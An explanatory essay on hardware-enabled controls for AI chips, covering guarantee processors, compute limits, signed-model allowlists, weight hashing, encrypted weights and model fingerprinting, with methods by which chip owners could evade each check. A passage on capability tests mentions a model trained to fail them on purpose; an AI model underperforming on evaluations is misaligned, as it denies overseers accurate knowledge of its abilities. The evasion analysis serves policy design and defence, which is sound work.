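Integrated hardware has the best access to data and is the hardest to tamper with, because the signals stay inside the chip. But a proprietary chip is difficult for outsiders to audit, and older chips would remain useful for years after the new ones appeared.

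Firmware may have more access to the GPU than its normal function would suggest. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processor cores on each GPU for management and security. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, according to a source quoted by Petrie and Aarne. If that is right, new firmware might be able to inspect the weights. But only Nvidia could sign that firmware, and the cores may be far too slow to check much of the data.

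Software can already produce some evidence of how someone trained a model. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on systems that use trusted execution environments to sign records of the code and data a machine loads. But the machine's owner could still run another model in a program that keeps no records.

Petrie and Aarne suggest closing this gap by having auditors check such records before a chip's license is renewed. This would need no new hardware, but the records would have to account for all of the chip's time. Otherwise, an owner could leave out the forbidden work.

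### Checking the work

Even with access to the data, the guarantee processor needs a way to decide whether the work is allowed. Petrie and Aarne consider four methods.

The simplest option is to keep logs for a human auditor. At random moments, the hardware takes a hash of the chip's memory and stores it securely. The owner later has to produce full copies of the memory that match these hashes, plus the code and data that explain how one copy led to the next. An auditor could then compare the weights themselves with a list of forbidden models. The owner would have to reveal trade secrets, though, and skilled engineers could spend a long time on the audit and still miss carefully disguised work. Regulators could reduce the loss of privacy by opening the logs only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. In either case, the forbidden model would already have run, and a short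 session might fall between two snapshots.

Automatic scanning is meant to classify the work without the owner's help, using measurements such as power consumption, memory use, clock cycles and traffic between chips. This keeps the details private and requires no changes to the owner's programs, but it relies on typical patterns, so it will sometimes be wrong. It would also be poor at distinguishing two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

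After a false positive, an honest developer might have to reveal their work to prove that it is legal. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, harmless example that triggers the same mistake. False negatives are harder to handle. Someone who has the classifier can keep modifying a forbidden workload until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would make this more difficult, but it would conflict with the aim of letting everyone audit the system, and a government might steal the classifier anyway. Regulators could also rescan old logs with improved classifiers. This might deter a company that fears later discovery, but not someone who needs to use a model only once.

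The third method has the developer declare the work as a compute graph, a record of each operation and the blocks of data that go into and come out of it. The guarantee processor checks that the chip really performs the declared operations, for example by recalculating a random sample. If it rechecked 1 result in 192, someone who falsified a single result would almost always get away with it. The chance of getting away with 1,000 false results would be

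(191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

The developer could declare the whole graph in advance, so the hardware could reject forbidden work before it starts. But a fixed graph can't properly describe a mixture-of-experts model, because the choice of experts depends on the data. Rice's theorem also limits what can be learned by analyzing programs in advance, since it shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this limit matters for AI workloads, which mostly consist of simple operations on large arrays.

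A dynamic declaration avoids both problems by recording each operation as it happens, at the price of large logs. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip runs 10 kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe:

10 kernels × 1 KB = 10 KB per second for one chip

10 KB × 100,000 chips = 1 GB per second

With a million chips this becomes 10 GB per second, more than a solid-state drive can write, so no device could keep a copy of the full graph. The devices would have to divide the analysis or store summaries.

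Ten kernels a second also seems low for running a language model. If a model with 80 layers used five kernels per layer and produced 29 tokens a second, it would launch 11,600 kernels a second, and one chip would produce about 12 MB of log entries a second. The log should compress well because the sequence would be much the same for every token, but the original estimate could still be far too low for this kind of work.

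A compute graph also doesn't identify a model unless it includes a hash or other identifier for the weights. Petrie and colleagues already propose including hashes of training data in similar records, so adding a hash of the weights would be a small change, though it would identify only exact copies.

Finally, the manufacturer could make the chip accessible only through an approved programming framework. Developers would have to state a model's size and structure when they loaded it, and the framework could leave out the functions needed for forbidden work. This should cause few false positives, because the framework would not have to guess what a program does. However, developers would lose their current freedom to write any kernel they like. Adapting PyTorch, the popular framework, would save effort, but it wasn't designed to resist attacks by its own users. The method also fails completely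 if someone finds another way to send instructions to the chip.

Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research focus on dynamic compute graphs, with the other methods as faster alternatives. That makes sense for verifying how someone trained a large model, but a restricted framework looks simpler for deciding whether a chip may run a particular model, because it can check the weights when the user loads them.

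### Prototypes and funding

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, gave an optimistic timetable, predicting that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the maturity of the components between 2 and 6 on a standard nine-level scale and set a target of at least 7 for all of them.

In their report of the same month, Petrie and colleagues mentioned a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts. It was expected to cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype took high-resolution power measurements. These may help distinguish types of work, but the prototype fell far short of an interlock that inspects everything entering the chip.

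Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. It would have a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock in the network card, and automatic checks of dynamic compute graphs. Their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Deployment could follow in two to four years if the result fits easily into existing data centers; otherwise it would have to wait for the chip designers. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. Even a prompt start in 2025 would probably have missed part of that construction.

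The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a related prototype called GUARD, led by the defense company Northrop Grumman. GUARD pairs a commercial Nvidia GPU with a separate security component, which checks that the environment is safe before letting the GPU process critical information. Like a guarantee processor, this component controls whether another device can operate. But GUARD is meant to protect the owner's data from intruders, while a flexHEG may have to enforce rules against the owner.

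### Who may change the rules

AI changes quickly, so the designers want to be able to update the rules on chips already in use, but whoever controls the updates could abuse them, for example to disable a rival's chips. The main protection is to require signatures from several parties. The guarantee processor would store a list of n approved signers and install an update only if at least k of them had signed it.

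With seven governments and a threshold of five, no single government could impose a rule, and a thief would need to steal five keys. But any three governments could block an update, including an urgent security fix. The threshold could depend on the type of update, with a large majority required for a whole new system and a smaller one for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Updates could also change the list of signers or the threshold. This is useful if governments join or leave an agreement, but a coalition that reached the threshold once could remove all the other signers.

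Owners might refuse to install firmware with stricter rules. To prevent this, each chip could need a license that is renewed regularly and specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may use. If licenses lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for at most that long.

Requiring several signatures does not protect against signers who agree to abuse their power together. Dalrymple originally planned for the rules to limit all future rules, for instance by permanently forbidding any requirement to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" with mathematical precision, then write a permanent layer of firmware that enforces the definitions and has no serious bugs.

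A more modest proposed protection is a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of permissions that a chip always keeps, even if its license or normal rules expire. It works like a bill of rights for chip owners, but authorities couldn't reliably correct a loophole in it later.

Countries would also need to trust the hardware that checks the signatures. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would run the same checks on both processors and lock if the results differed. A backdoor in one processor then wouldn't be enough to get around the rules. The second processor would add to the cost, perhaps raising the overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, and either bloc might be able to sabotage the device by making its processor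 return a different result.

### From compute limits to trusted computations

Most of the rules the designers discuss concern training. The simplest is a limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into a model. Each guarantee processor would keep a count for its own chip and attach its full list of counts, one per chip, to any data it sends. Keeping the counts separate avoids counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The separate counts take up only about 30 MB for a million chips.

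Developers could try to evade the limit by splitting one long training run into several and presenting the earlier results as new data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose delaying large amounts of unexplained data. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take ten stages and more than two years of waiting.

Another rule could require regular tests of a model's capabilities and stop the training if the score was too high. This only works if a developer can't train the model to fail the tests on purpose, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

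Controlled deployment comes closer to restricting which models a chip runs. The guarantee processor would encrypt a model's weights so that only approved flexHEG devices could decrypt them, and those devices would run the model only with certain safeguards. This could work well for a new model that never leaves the system, but not for one whose weights are already public, because anyone can run those on another chip.

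To restrict public models, the chip would have to accept only a set of trusted computations. Petrie and colleagues include something similar in the baseline ruleset, called "irrevocably allowed workloads". Authorities would sign a specific workload as safe, such as running one model with particular safeguards, and the chip would always be allowed to run it. They could also sign ordinary programs, such as common simulations. If they signed the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models could operate without a license. Owners would need a license mainly for developing models or for general computing.

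This would turn the baseline into an allowlist for any chip without a license. But the permissions would be permanent, which is risky because people may not discover a model's dangers until long after its release. An allowlist in the normal, updatable rules would avoid this problem, but owners would lose the guarantee that they could keep using the models they relied on. Even a perfect list could not account for what people do with a model's answers. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip used to search software for vulnerabilities cannot detect whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

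The baseline might also exempt small groups of chips from the list of trusted models. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a cluster run anything if it is too small to be highly dangerous, or so small that bad actors could easily get the same computing power elsewhere. They consider restrictions at that scale largely futile. Aarne and Petrie expect that consumer GPUs could be exempt. Under those rules, the list would restrict a large data center but not someone who runs a downloaded model on one machine.

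## Running only signed models

An allowlist chip would run a model only if an authority had approved it. Many parts of this scheme already exist separately, since developers sign models, hash them on GPUs and encrypt them for particular devices.

### From evaluation to refusal

Suppose an authority wants to approve a language model. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The authority tests the model and judges it safe enough.
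2. The authority computes a hash of the weights and signs it.
3. When a user loads the model, the chip hashes the weights as they arrive and verifies the signature.
4. The chip locks the memory that holds the weights, so that nobody can change them.
5. The chip refuses to run a model from any memory that it hasn't checked and locked.

Ordinary software can already do the second and third steps. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) describes a tool that signs a model with a certificate using one command and verifies it using another. The signature doesn't show that anyone tested the model, so a dangerous model could pass every later check if the authority skipped the first step.

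The authority should also sign the program that runs the model. The authority may have tested the model together with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and another program could leave the filter out.

Without the fifth step, an owner could load a small approved model, pass the check, and then run a forbidden model in the rest of the memory. To prevent this, the chip would have to control the programs as well, by running only signed kernels that take their weights from locked memory. A simpler rule would require every matrix multiplication to take one of its inputs from locked memory, but approved language models would break it too. In attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, the chip multiplies two matrices that it has just computed from the conversation. Both are in ordinary memory because they change with every token. If the chip allowed this, an owner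 could put forbidden weights in the same ordinary memory.

Adapters cause a similar problem. Low-rank adaptation, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The original weights would still match their signature, even though the model might behave very differently. The chip would need to require a signature for the adapter too.

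### Weights that change after the check

If the chip skips the fourth step, an owner can load an approved model and overwrite its weights once the check finishes. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how it could work today. The machine's main processor usually hashes the model and then sends it to the GPU, so an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory can change the weights after they are hashed.

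One proposal is to hash the model on the GPU that will run it. This prevents an attacker from altering the weights between the check and the GPU, but they could still be altered in GPU memory afterwards. Some network cards and storage drives can write to that memory without involving the main processor. An effective lock on the weights would therefore have to block writes from other devices, the driver and the owner's kernels.

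Existing tools are also designed to stop a different attacker. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) present software that checks a model once it is in GPU memory, to protect users from tampered downloads. They assume that the user is honest. Sentry is a Python library, so a user who doesn't want the check can skip it. On an allowlist chip, the owner may be the attacker, so the firmware would have to start the check and receive the result without the owner's help.

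Spoczynski and Melara's framework would eventually tie the check to hardware through Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the GPU. They list GPU hashing as available now, and hardware attestation and tamper-proof checks as future features. Even with those features, the user's program could still change the model's weights unless the chip also locked them.

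### What hashing costs

A standard hash function works through a file from beginning to end, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and has many GPU threads hash different blocks at once. The GPU then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and a change to any block changes the final hash.

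The largest model in the tests was GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters and a size of 8.6 GB. The main processor took 26 seconds to hash it with a standard function called SHA3, according to Gan and Ghodsi, and an RTX A6000 workstation GPU was 269 times faster. This implies a speed of

8.6 GB ÷ (26 s ÷ 269) ≈ 89 GB/s

The fastest method needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory. The GPU's advantage was smaller with SHA-256, another common hash function, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

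Spoczynski and Melara claim that their approach takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 GB/s. The A6000 could not reach that speed because its memory moves only 768 GB/s. A newer GPU might, but the slower figure seems a safer basis for an estimate because it was measured.

Consider a model with 1 TB of weights. A single GPU working at 89 GB/s would take about 11 seconds to hash it. In practice the model would be too big for one GPU, so suppose that its owner spreads it over 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Each GPU then has to hash 62.5 GB:

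62.5 GB ÷ 89 GB/s ≈ 0.7 seconds

This is a trivial delay when someone loads the model. The weights have to reach the GPU anyway, which takes about a second over a PCIe connection that carries 64 GB/s in each direction. Hashing the whole model on the main processor at the SHA3 speed from the test would take about 50 minutes. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256 would take 50–100 hours, or 6–12 minutes per TB.

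A chip that couldn't lock its memory might hash the weights again at regular intervals:

| Interval | Share of each GPU's time spent on hashing |
|---|---|
| Every hour | 0.02% |
| Every minute | 1.2% |
| Every 10 seconds | 7% |
| Every token | About 97% |

The last row assumes an ordinary model and a memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s. Each GPU could then read its weights in 21 milliseconds to produce a token, but hashing them first would take 700 milliseconds.

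Checking every minute is affordable, but it leaves most of the minute unguarded. An owner who knew the schedule could swap in a forbidden model after one check and restore the approved model before the next. Random timing would help against long sessions. However, if the checks came once a minute on average, a forbidden session of 10 seconds would escape with a probability of

e^(−10/60) ≈ 85%

Repeated hashing is therefore a poor substitute for locking the memory when a short session is enough to do harm. It would work better as a backup, in case someone found a way to unlock the memory.

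### Encrypted weights

A developer can also distribute encrypted weights and give the key only to approved devices, as in the flexHEG plans for controlled deployment. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to run models this way. One reason to do this is to let customers run a model on their own machines without being able to copy it.

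The device starts a trusted execution environment, loads the program that will run the model, and attests to what it has loaded. A key service sends the decryption key only if the attestation matches the expected values. The environment then decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If the GPU has its own trusted execution environment, it can receive the key directly, and the main processor passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a trusted environment on the main processor can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the GPU. In both cases, the weights must be unencrypted when the GPU uses them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for AI models at this scale.

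Encrypting a model is a stronger restriction than only signing it, because older GPUs that don't check signatures will run a signed model but can't run an encrypted one without the key. The developer can also require the device to request the key each time it starts, which allows the developer to withdraw permission later.

Much of this is already on the market. By June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered cloud services with trusted execution environments, and Nvidia's H100 GPU supported them. These services provide some of the necessary guarantees, but a developer would still have to build the rest of the system. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that recommends further measures, such as protection against physical attacks and an audit of all the code that can access the weights.

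But key release only controls which devices can run a particular model. The same H100 will also run any unencrypted model that its owner downloads. Restricting the device's choice of models as well would require a chip that could only load weights encrypted by an approved authority, and nobody appears to sell one.

One successful attack on a trusted execution environment could also permanently make a protected model's weights public. Even if the protection held, users would lose much of what makes open weights attractive, including the freedom to study the model and fine-tune it without permission.

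### Certificates for models

The forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes requiring a model to have a certificate showing that it met a safety standard. It compares this to the certificates that secure websites. A website operator gets a certificate from an organization such as Let's Encrypt, and browsers use it to set up an encrypted connection.

The proposal leaves several questions open, including who would issue the certificates and how the issuers would decide that a model is safe. Encryption has well-defined standards, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that a language model won't help with something dangerous.

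Instead, the post suggests certifying that a model is still in its original form. If developers generally release models with reasonable safeguards, the GPU could refuse to run versions fine-tuned to remove those safeguards. This would be much easier to check, because a hash is enough. But this check would approve an original model with weak safeguards and reject a harmless fine-tuned version of a safe one. The author acknowledges the second problem, asking whether the rule would hold back researchers and hobbyists.

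One possible concession is to require certificates only for very powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level on Anthropic's safety scale. This would spare most hobbyists, but the GPU would have to determine how powerful an unsigned model is. An owner could leave out the certificate and claim that the file contains a weaker model, or no model at all.

The comparison with websites also has a weakness that the post doesn't discuss. A browser checks certificates to protect its user, who doesn't want to send a password to an impostor, whereas a GPU would check them to stop its owner from running certain models. Web certificates work even though anyone can modify a browser, because few people have a reason to disable the check. A GPU owner who wants to run a blocked model would have a reason, so model certificates would need much stronger protection.

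The author reports building a proof of concept on an AMD server processor. It might show that software can check a certificate before releasing a model, but it can't establish that a GPU would refuse models from other software. The author considers economic incentives and industry agreement bigger open questions than the technology. Nvidia would certainly need a reason to restrict its own products, but the technical problems look at least as serious if the chip's owner is trying to avoid the check.

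### Approving a whole workload

An authority could approve a complete job, including the program and its data, rather than just a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys several ways to do this and gives rough estimates of how long they would take to develop.

| Mechanism | What the chip would accept | Feasibility | Development time |
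|---|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | A particular job with a valid signature | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Software and firmware restrictions | Any job that uses only approved functions | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Allowlist of operations | GPU code that the authority has issued for a specific use | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Denylist of operations | Everything except forbidden operations | Low | 2–15 years |

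Workload approval is a more detailed version of the device license. It gives the authority the most control, but a verifier may need extensive access to a developer's algorithms to judge each job. It would also be slow if a researcher needed a new signature after every change to a program.

Software and firmware restrictions set general limits instead. For example, a chip might block training across more than 16 GPUs, or might train only approved models. A developer could then start new jobs within these limits without asking permission. The limits are hard to enforce against someone looking for a way around them, especially if the chip has no expiring license to force updates.

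For running a downloaded model, the allowlist of operations is the closest match to the five-step procedure. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an authority certifies running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a particular type of Nvidia server and issues the exact GPU code for it. The denylist would block operations such as backpropagation, which training uses to work out how to adjust each weight. Scher and Thiergart warn that blocking backpropagation may be impossible because it is mathematically similar to permitted operations.

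The estimates date from November 2024, so even if work had started immediately, the mechanisms rated as medium would have been ready between late 2026 and late 2029. Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political support and expect that making these restrictions robust on existing chips could be very difficult.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes workload certificates, which a chip would produce after running a workload. A certificate could state, for example, that a particular model produced a given answer from a given prompt. An open-source project has already developed a limited version.

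In the fuller design, the owner declares whether a job is training or running a model and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data. Trusted system software then checks this declaration against the code and what the chip does, because an owner might disguise the weights as ordinary input. Baker and colleagues consider identifying disguised weights an open problem.

The owner must also be unable to hide certificates that reveal forbidden work. A chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has produced, or an inspector could compare the computing time they cover with the total available. Suppose an owner's 1,000 GPUs provide 24,000 GPU-hours a day, and the owner presents certificates for 23,000. The missing 1,000 hours might not matter for a rule about very large training runs. But at 29 tokens a second per GPU, those hours would be enough to produce about 100 million tokens.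 A rule about running models therefore requires much more exact accounting of computing time.

A certificate alone reveals a violation only after it has happened, so Baker and colleagues, like Petrie and Aarne, suggest making license renewal depend on such records. A more ambitious option is for the chip to check the work automatically and immediately refuse any that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues' report covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities, so it gives little support for applying the same system to someone with a single GPU.

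### Programs that are not AI models

GPUs also run games, video editors, weather simulations and experimental code that researchers change many times a day. A chip with a strict allowlist would have to either refuse all of these programs until someone signed them or find a way to tell them apart from AI models.

Signing common programs in advance, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEGs, might be manageable for finished commercial products, but many programs generate GPU code while they run. Sentry, which checks the chip's models, also does this, so a chip that accepted only signed machine code would reject it. The authority could sign the compiler and trust whatever it produces, but then a user could use that compiler to compile the code for an unsigned language model.

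**Size limits.** The chip could let unsigned programs run as long as they used little memory. With a limit of 8 GB, for example, most student projects and many games would be unaffected, while some large simulations and film-rendering jobs would need a signature. Any unsigned model that fit within the limit could also run. At 4 bits per parameter, 8 GB is enough for the weights of a 16-billion-parameter model, not counting the memory needed for the conversation.

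Larger models could get around the limit in pieces. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB at 4 bits, so an owner could divide it among five or six GPUs. With only one GPU, the owner could keep the weights in the machine's main memory and send them over a few layers at a time. At 64 GB/s, this takes

35 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 0.55 seconds per token

or a little under two tokens a second. That is slow for a conversation, but perfectly usable for a question that someone can leave running overnight.

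Limiting speed rather than memory has a similar problem. The chip could turn off its specialized matrix circuits for unsigned programs, which would greatly slow down training and busy servers. But a single user needs much less arithmetic. At two operations per weight for each token, running the 70-billion-parameter model at 29 tokens a second requires about 4 trillion operations a second. The ordinary circuits in a high-end GPU can perform tens of trillions, so memory bandwidth would remain the main limit.

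A limit on the number of connected GPUs would be easier to justify, because most hobbyists and small research groups would never reach it. But like the flexHEG exemption for small clusters, it would not restrict anyone who runs a model on one machine.

An owner could declare that a job is a non-AI program, such as a simulation, and the chip would run it subject to later checks. For a physics program, Baker and colleagues suggest picking two consecutive saved states at random and rerunning the calculation from one to the next. For a program that screens possible drugs, an inspector could repeat the analysis for a random sample of them.

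A rerun would show that the declared program produced the declared results. But if the owner had hidden a language model inside the "simulation", the rerun could reproduce its results too. Baker and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which training code only copies finished weights that the owner has hidden in the training data. To catch such tricks, an inspector would have to examine the program itself and understand a great deal of unfamiliar code, and honest owners would lose some privacy. The inspection would also come after the work had finished, so the owner could use the results before the check unless the chip withheld them.

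The chip could confine unsigned programs to an approved framework like the one considered for flexHEGs. Game developers, for instance, would get functions for drawing scenes but none for loading a language model. This would preserve more privacy than an inspection.

The framework would work only if its functions were quite narrow. Modern games include their own small GPU programs for lighting and other effects, and these can multiply and add numbers in almost any order. Before GPUs had general programming tools, researchers ran scientific calculations on them by storing the numbers as image textures and presenting the arithmetic as graphics. Someone could do the same with model weights, though the model might run much more slowly. A framework restrictive enough to prevent this would also prevent many legitimate visual effects and most new research.

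A chip could combine these measures by allowing small unsigned programs, requiring a restricted framework for larger ones, and reserving full access for registered developers. Ordinary users would have fewer problems, but each exemption would add another way to run a forbidden model. A developer's unrestricted machine would be especially valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the rules.

A strict allowlist is much easier to justify on a chip that only runs finished models. Nobody would buy such a chip for games or simulations, so it could block unsigned code without disrupting them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that manufacturers could produce chips of this general type in one to four years, although their estimate is for chips that can't train models efficiently and have no check on the weights. The chip would be a separate product with fewer uses, so anyone who could still buy an ordinary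 GPU would have little reason to choose it.

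## Identifying which model a chip is running

A chip with an allowlist needs only an exact hash of each approved file, because it refuses any file that doesn't match. A chip with a denylist would have to recognize a forbidden model even after someone has altered its file, which changes the hash.

### Why a hash identifies a file

Even honest users often change model files. Spoczynski and Melara point out that fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) and quantization each require a new hash and signature. They estimate that a typical production system may have to check dozens of variants a day. A runtime can also rearrange the weights or split them among several GPUs, so a hash of GPU memory might not match the hash of the downloaded file.

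It is also possible to change a model's hash without changing anything it does. Consider a tiny network that takes a number x and has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, between its input and its output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, −3x)

y = 5h₁ + 4h₂

The file contains four weights: 2 and −3 for the connections into the units, then 5 and 4 for the connections out of them.

| Version | Weights in the file | y when x = 1 | y when x = −1 |
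|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −3, 5, 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Units swapped | −3, 2, 4, 5 | 10 | 12 |
| First unit rescaled | 4, −3, 2.5, 4 | 10 | 12 |

Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. Rescaling doubles the weight into the first unit and halves the weight out of it. These changes cancel because max(0, 4x) is always twice max(0, 2x). All three versions therefore give the same output for every x, but their files contain different bytes and so have unrelated hashes.

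Large language models have the same symmetry. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, describe a type of block that most of them use:

output = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Each feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B has three weight matrices, G, U and D. Someone can reorder the rows of G and U, and the columns of D to match, and get the same output apart from tiny rounding differences. Each block has 14,336 hidden units, so the number of possible orders for a single block has more than 50,000 digits, and no denylist could include all the resulting hashes.

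### Fingerprints from the weights

One solution is to measure something that these changes leave alone. In the small network, multiply the weight into each unit by the weight out of it, then add the results:

- Original: 2 × 5 + (−3) × 4 = −2
- Swapped: (−3) × 4 + 2 × 5 = −2
- Rescaled: 4 × 2.5 + (−3) × 4 = −2

This number is an invariant. An unrelated network could easily have the same value, but in a language model the corresponding products are matrices with millions of entries, which are very unlikely to match by chance.

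*HuRef* (2023), by Boyi Zeng, Lizheng Wang and colleagues, uses three invariants of this kind. It starts from the observation that once a model's initial training has converged, further training barely changes the direction of its weights, treated as one long list of numbers. Reordering the weights does change that direction, so the method compares products of weight matrices instead. It measures their cosine similarity:

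similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and usually close to 0 if they are long and unrelated.

The invariants cancel reordering exactly, but they still drift when someone trains the model for long enough. A newer method, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, is meant to withstand more training. It uses only the embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token, and two matrices per layer, called query and key, which determine how tokens attend to each other. The comparison has four steps:

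1. Take the embeddings of the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
2. Match each column of one embedding table to the most similar column of the other, allowing for flipped signs. This reveals any reordering.
3. Undo the reordering in the query and key matrices.
4. Compare the matrices layer by layer and average the scores.

The fourth step uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a matrix X, the product XXᵀ is a table of how strongly each row resembles every other row. CKA centers the tables for two matrices and computes their cosine similarity. An owner could disguise X by multiplying it by a rotation U, but this has no effect on the table:

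(XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a base model and its derivative, and on 90 pairs of unrelated models. They compared it with HuRef and with REEF, which uses a model's internal activity. For each kind of change, the table shows how many of 10 derivatives each method recognized when the threshold allowed at most 1% of unrelated pairs to match.

| Change to the base model | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
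|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Long continued pretraining | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Copying parts to make a mixture of experts | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Adding images, audio or video | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Pruning | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total of 60** | **52** | **18** | **60** |

HuRef did worst on models with a lot of extra training, such as a coding model its developers made by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. AWM still recognized that coding model easily.

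A perfect score on this test is less conclusive than it sounds. With 90 unrelated pairs, a 1% limit means no false matches at all. If the true rate were 3%, a test on 90 independent pairs would still find none about 6% of the time:

0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 0.06

The pairs also came from only 20 models, so they were not independent. The sample is too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent, which would be serious for a check on millions of GPUs.

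The size of the gap between the groups is better evidence. Derivatives of Llama 2 7B typically scored above 96%, while the highest score for any unrelated pair was 1.5%. But the gap was much narrower for a 1-billion-parameter model that Meta pruned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its reported score, 12.14 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, converts to a similarity of only about 3.8%, so a model altered slightly more might have gone unrecognized.

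The test did not include quantization or merging, both common among people who download models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tried HuRef's invariants after GPTQ, a popular quantization method. They remained robust on most models but were unstable on OLMo-2-7b. The robustness on most models is roughly what one would expect, since quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value and should disturb the overall pattern less than long training does.

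Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones derived from the same base model. A fingerprint should often identify that base model, but it may not show which of its derivatives were merged.

An owner could also deliberately train a model to change its fingerprint. *SELF* (2025) tests this on a fingerprint made from singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches its inputs. The attack fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to move its fingerprint away from the original, and in one version also toward that of Qwen2.5-7B. The fingerprint stayed close to the original even after the model's performance became much worse. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method, and that method's developers chose the attacks.

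### Fingerprints from activations

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. REEF compares activations instead of weights, so its result doesn't depend on how the owner has arranged the weights in memory.

*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduces the procedure on 34 public models. It runs the same 200 prompts through each model, for a total of 6,800 runs, and records the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt. This gives a 200-row table for each model, and CKA compares the tables from two models. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.816.

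However, unrelated models can also score highly. In Zeng and colleagues' test, REEF gave unrelated pairs an average similarity of 42% for models with about 7 billion parameters and 47% for those with about 13 billion. Many pairs scored above 80% and some above 95%, higher than the two related Qwen models, though the two studies may have used different settings. A likely reason is that models trained on similar text learn to represent it in similar ways.

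Yet in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), both REEF and HuRef identified the correct base for all 48 derived models. This task was easier because each method only had to choose the best match among six families, one of which was always correct. A chip would also have to handle models unrelated to any on its list. If it always picked the closest entry, it would flag every harmless model as forbidden. Zeng and colleagues' test is therefore more relevant to a denylist.

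The same comparison included two methods that only ask a model questions and look for a secret answer planted in advance. They succeeded in 52% and 58% of cases. They would not work on a model published without a planted answer.

Activations have an advantage over weights for identifying pruned models, because removing rows and columns changes the shapes of the weight matrices. *AttnDiff* (2026) fingerprints a model by how its attention differs between paired prompts. Every pruned model in the test scored at least 0.9879 against its original, while HuRef's similarity scores collapsed after aggressive pruning. REEF's scores also remained relatively high after quantization, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. But high scores for related models are useful only if unrelated models score much lower, and REEF had trouble separating the two.

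### Testing whether two models share an origin

Zhu and colleagues calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models started training from separate random weights. A similarity score alone doesn't give this probability.

The basic test uses the symmetry of hidden units. Their order is arbitrary before training, and ordinary training methods don't favor any order. If models A and B are unrelated, a copy of A with its hidden units shuffled should resemble B as much as A does. The test makes 99 such copies and checks whether A resembles B more than all of them do, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 100.

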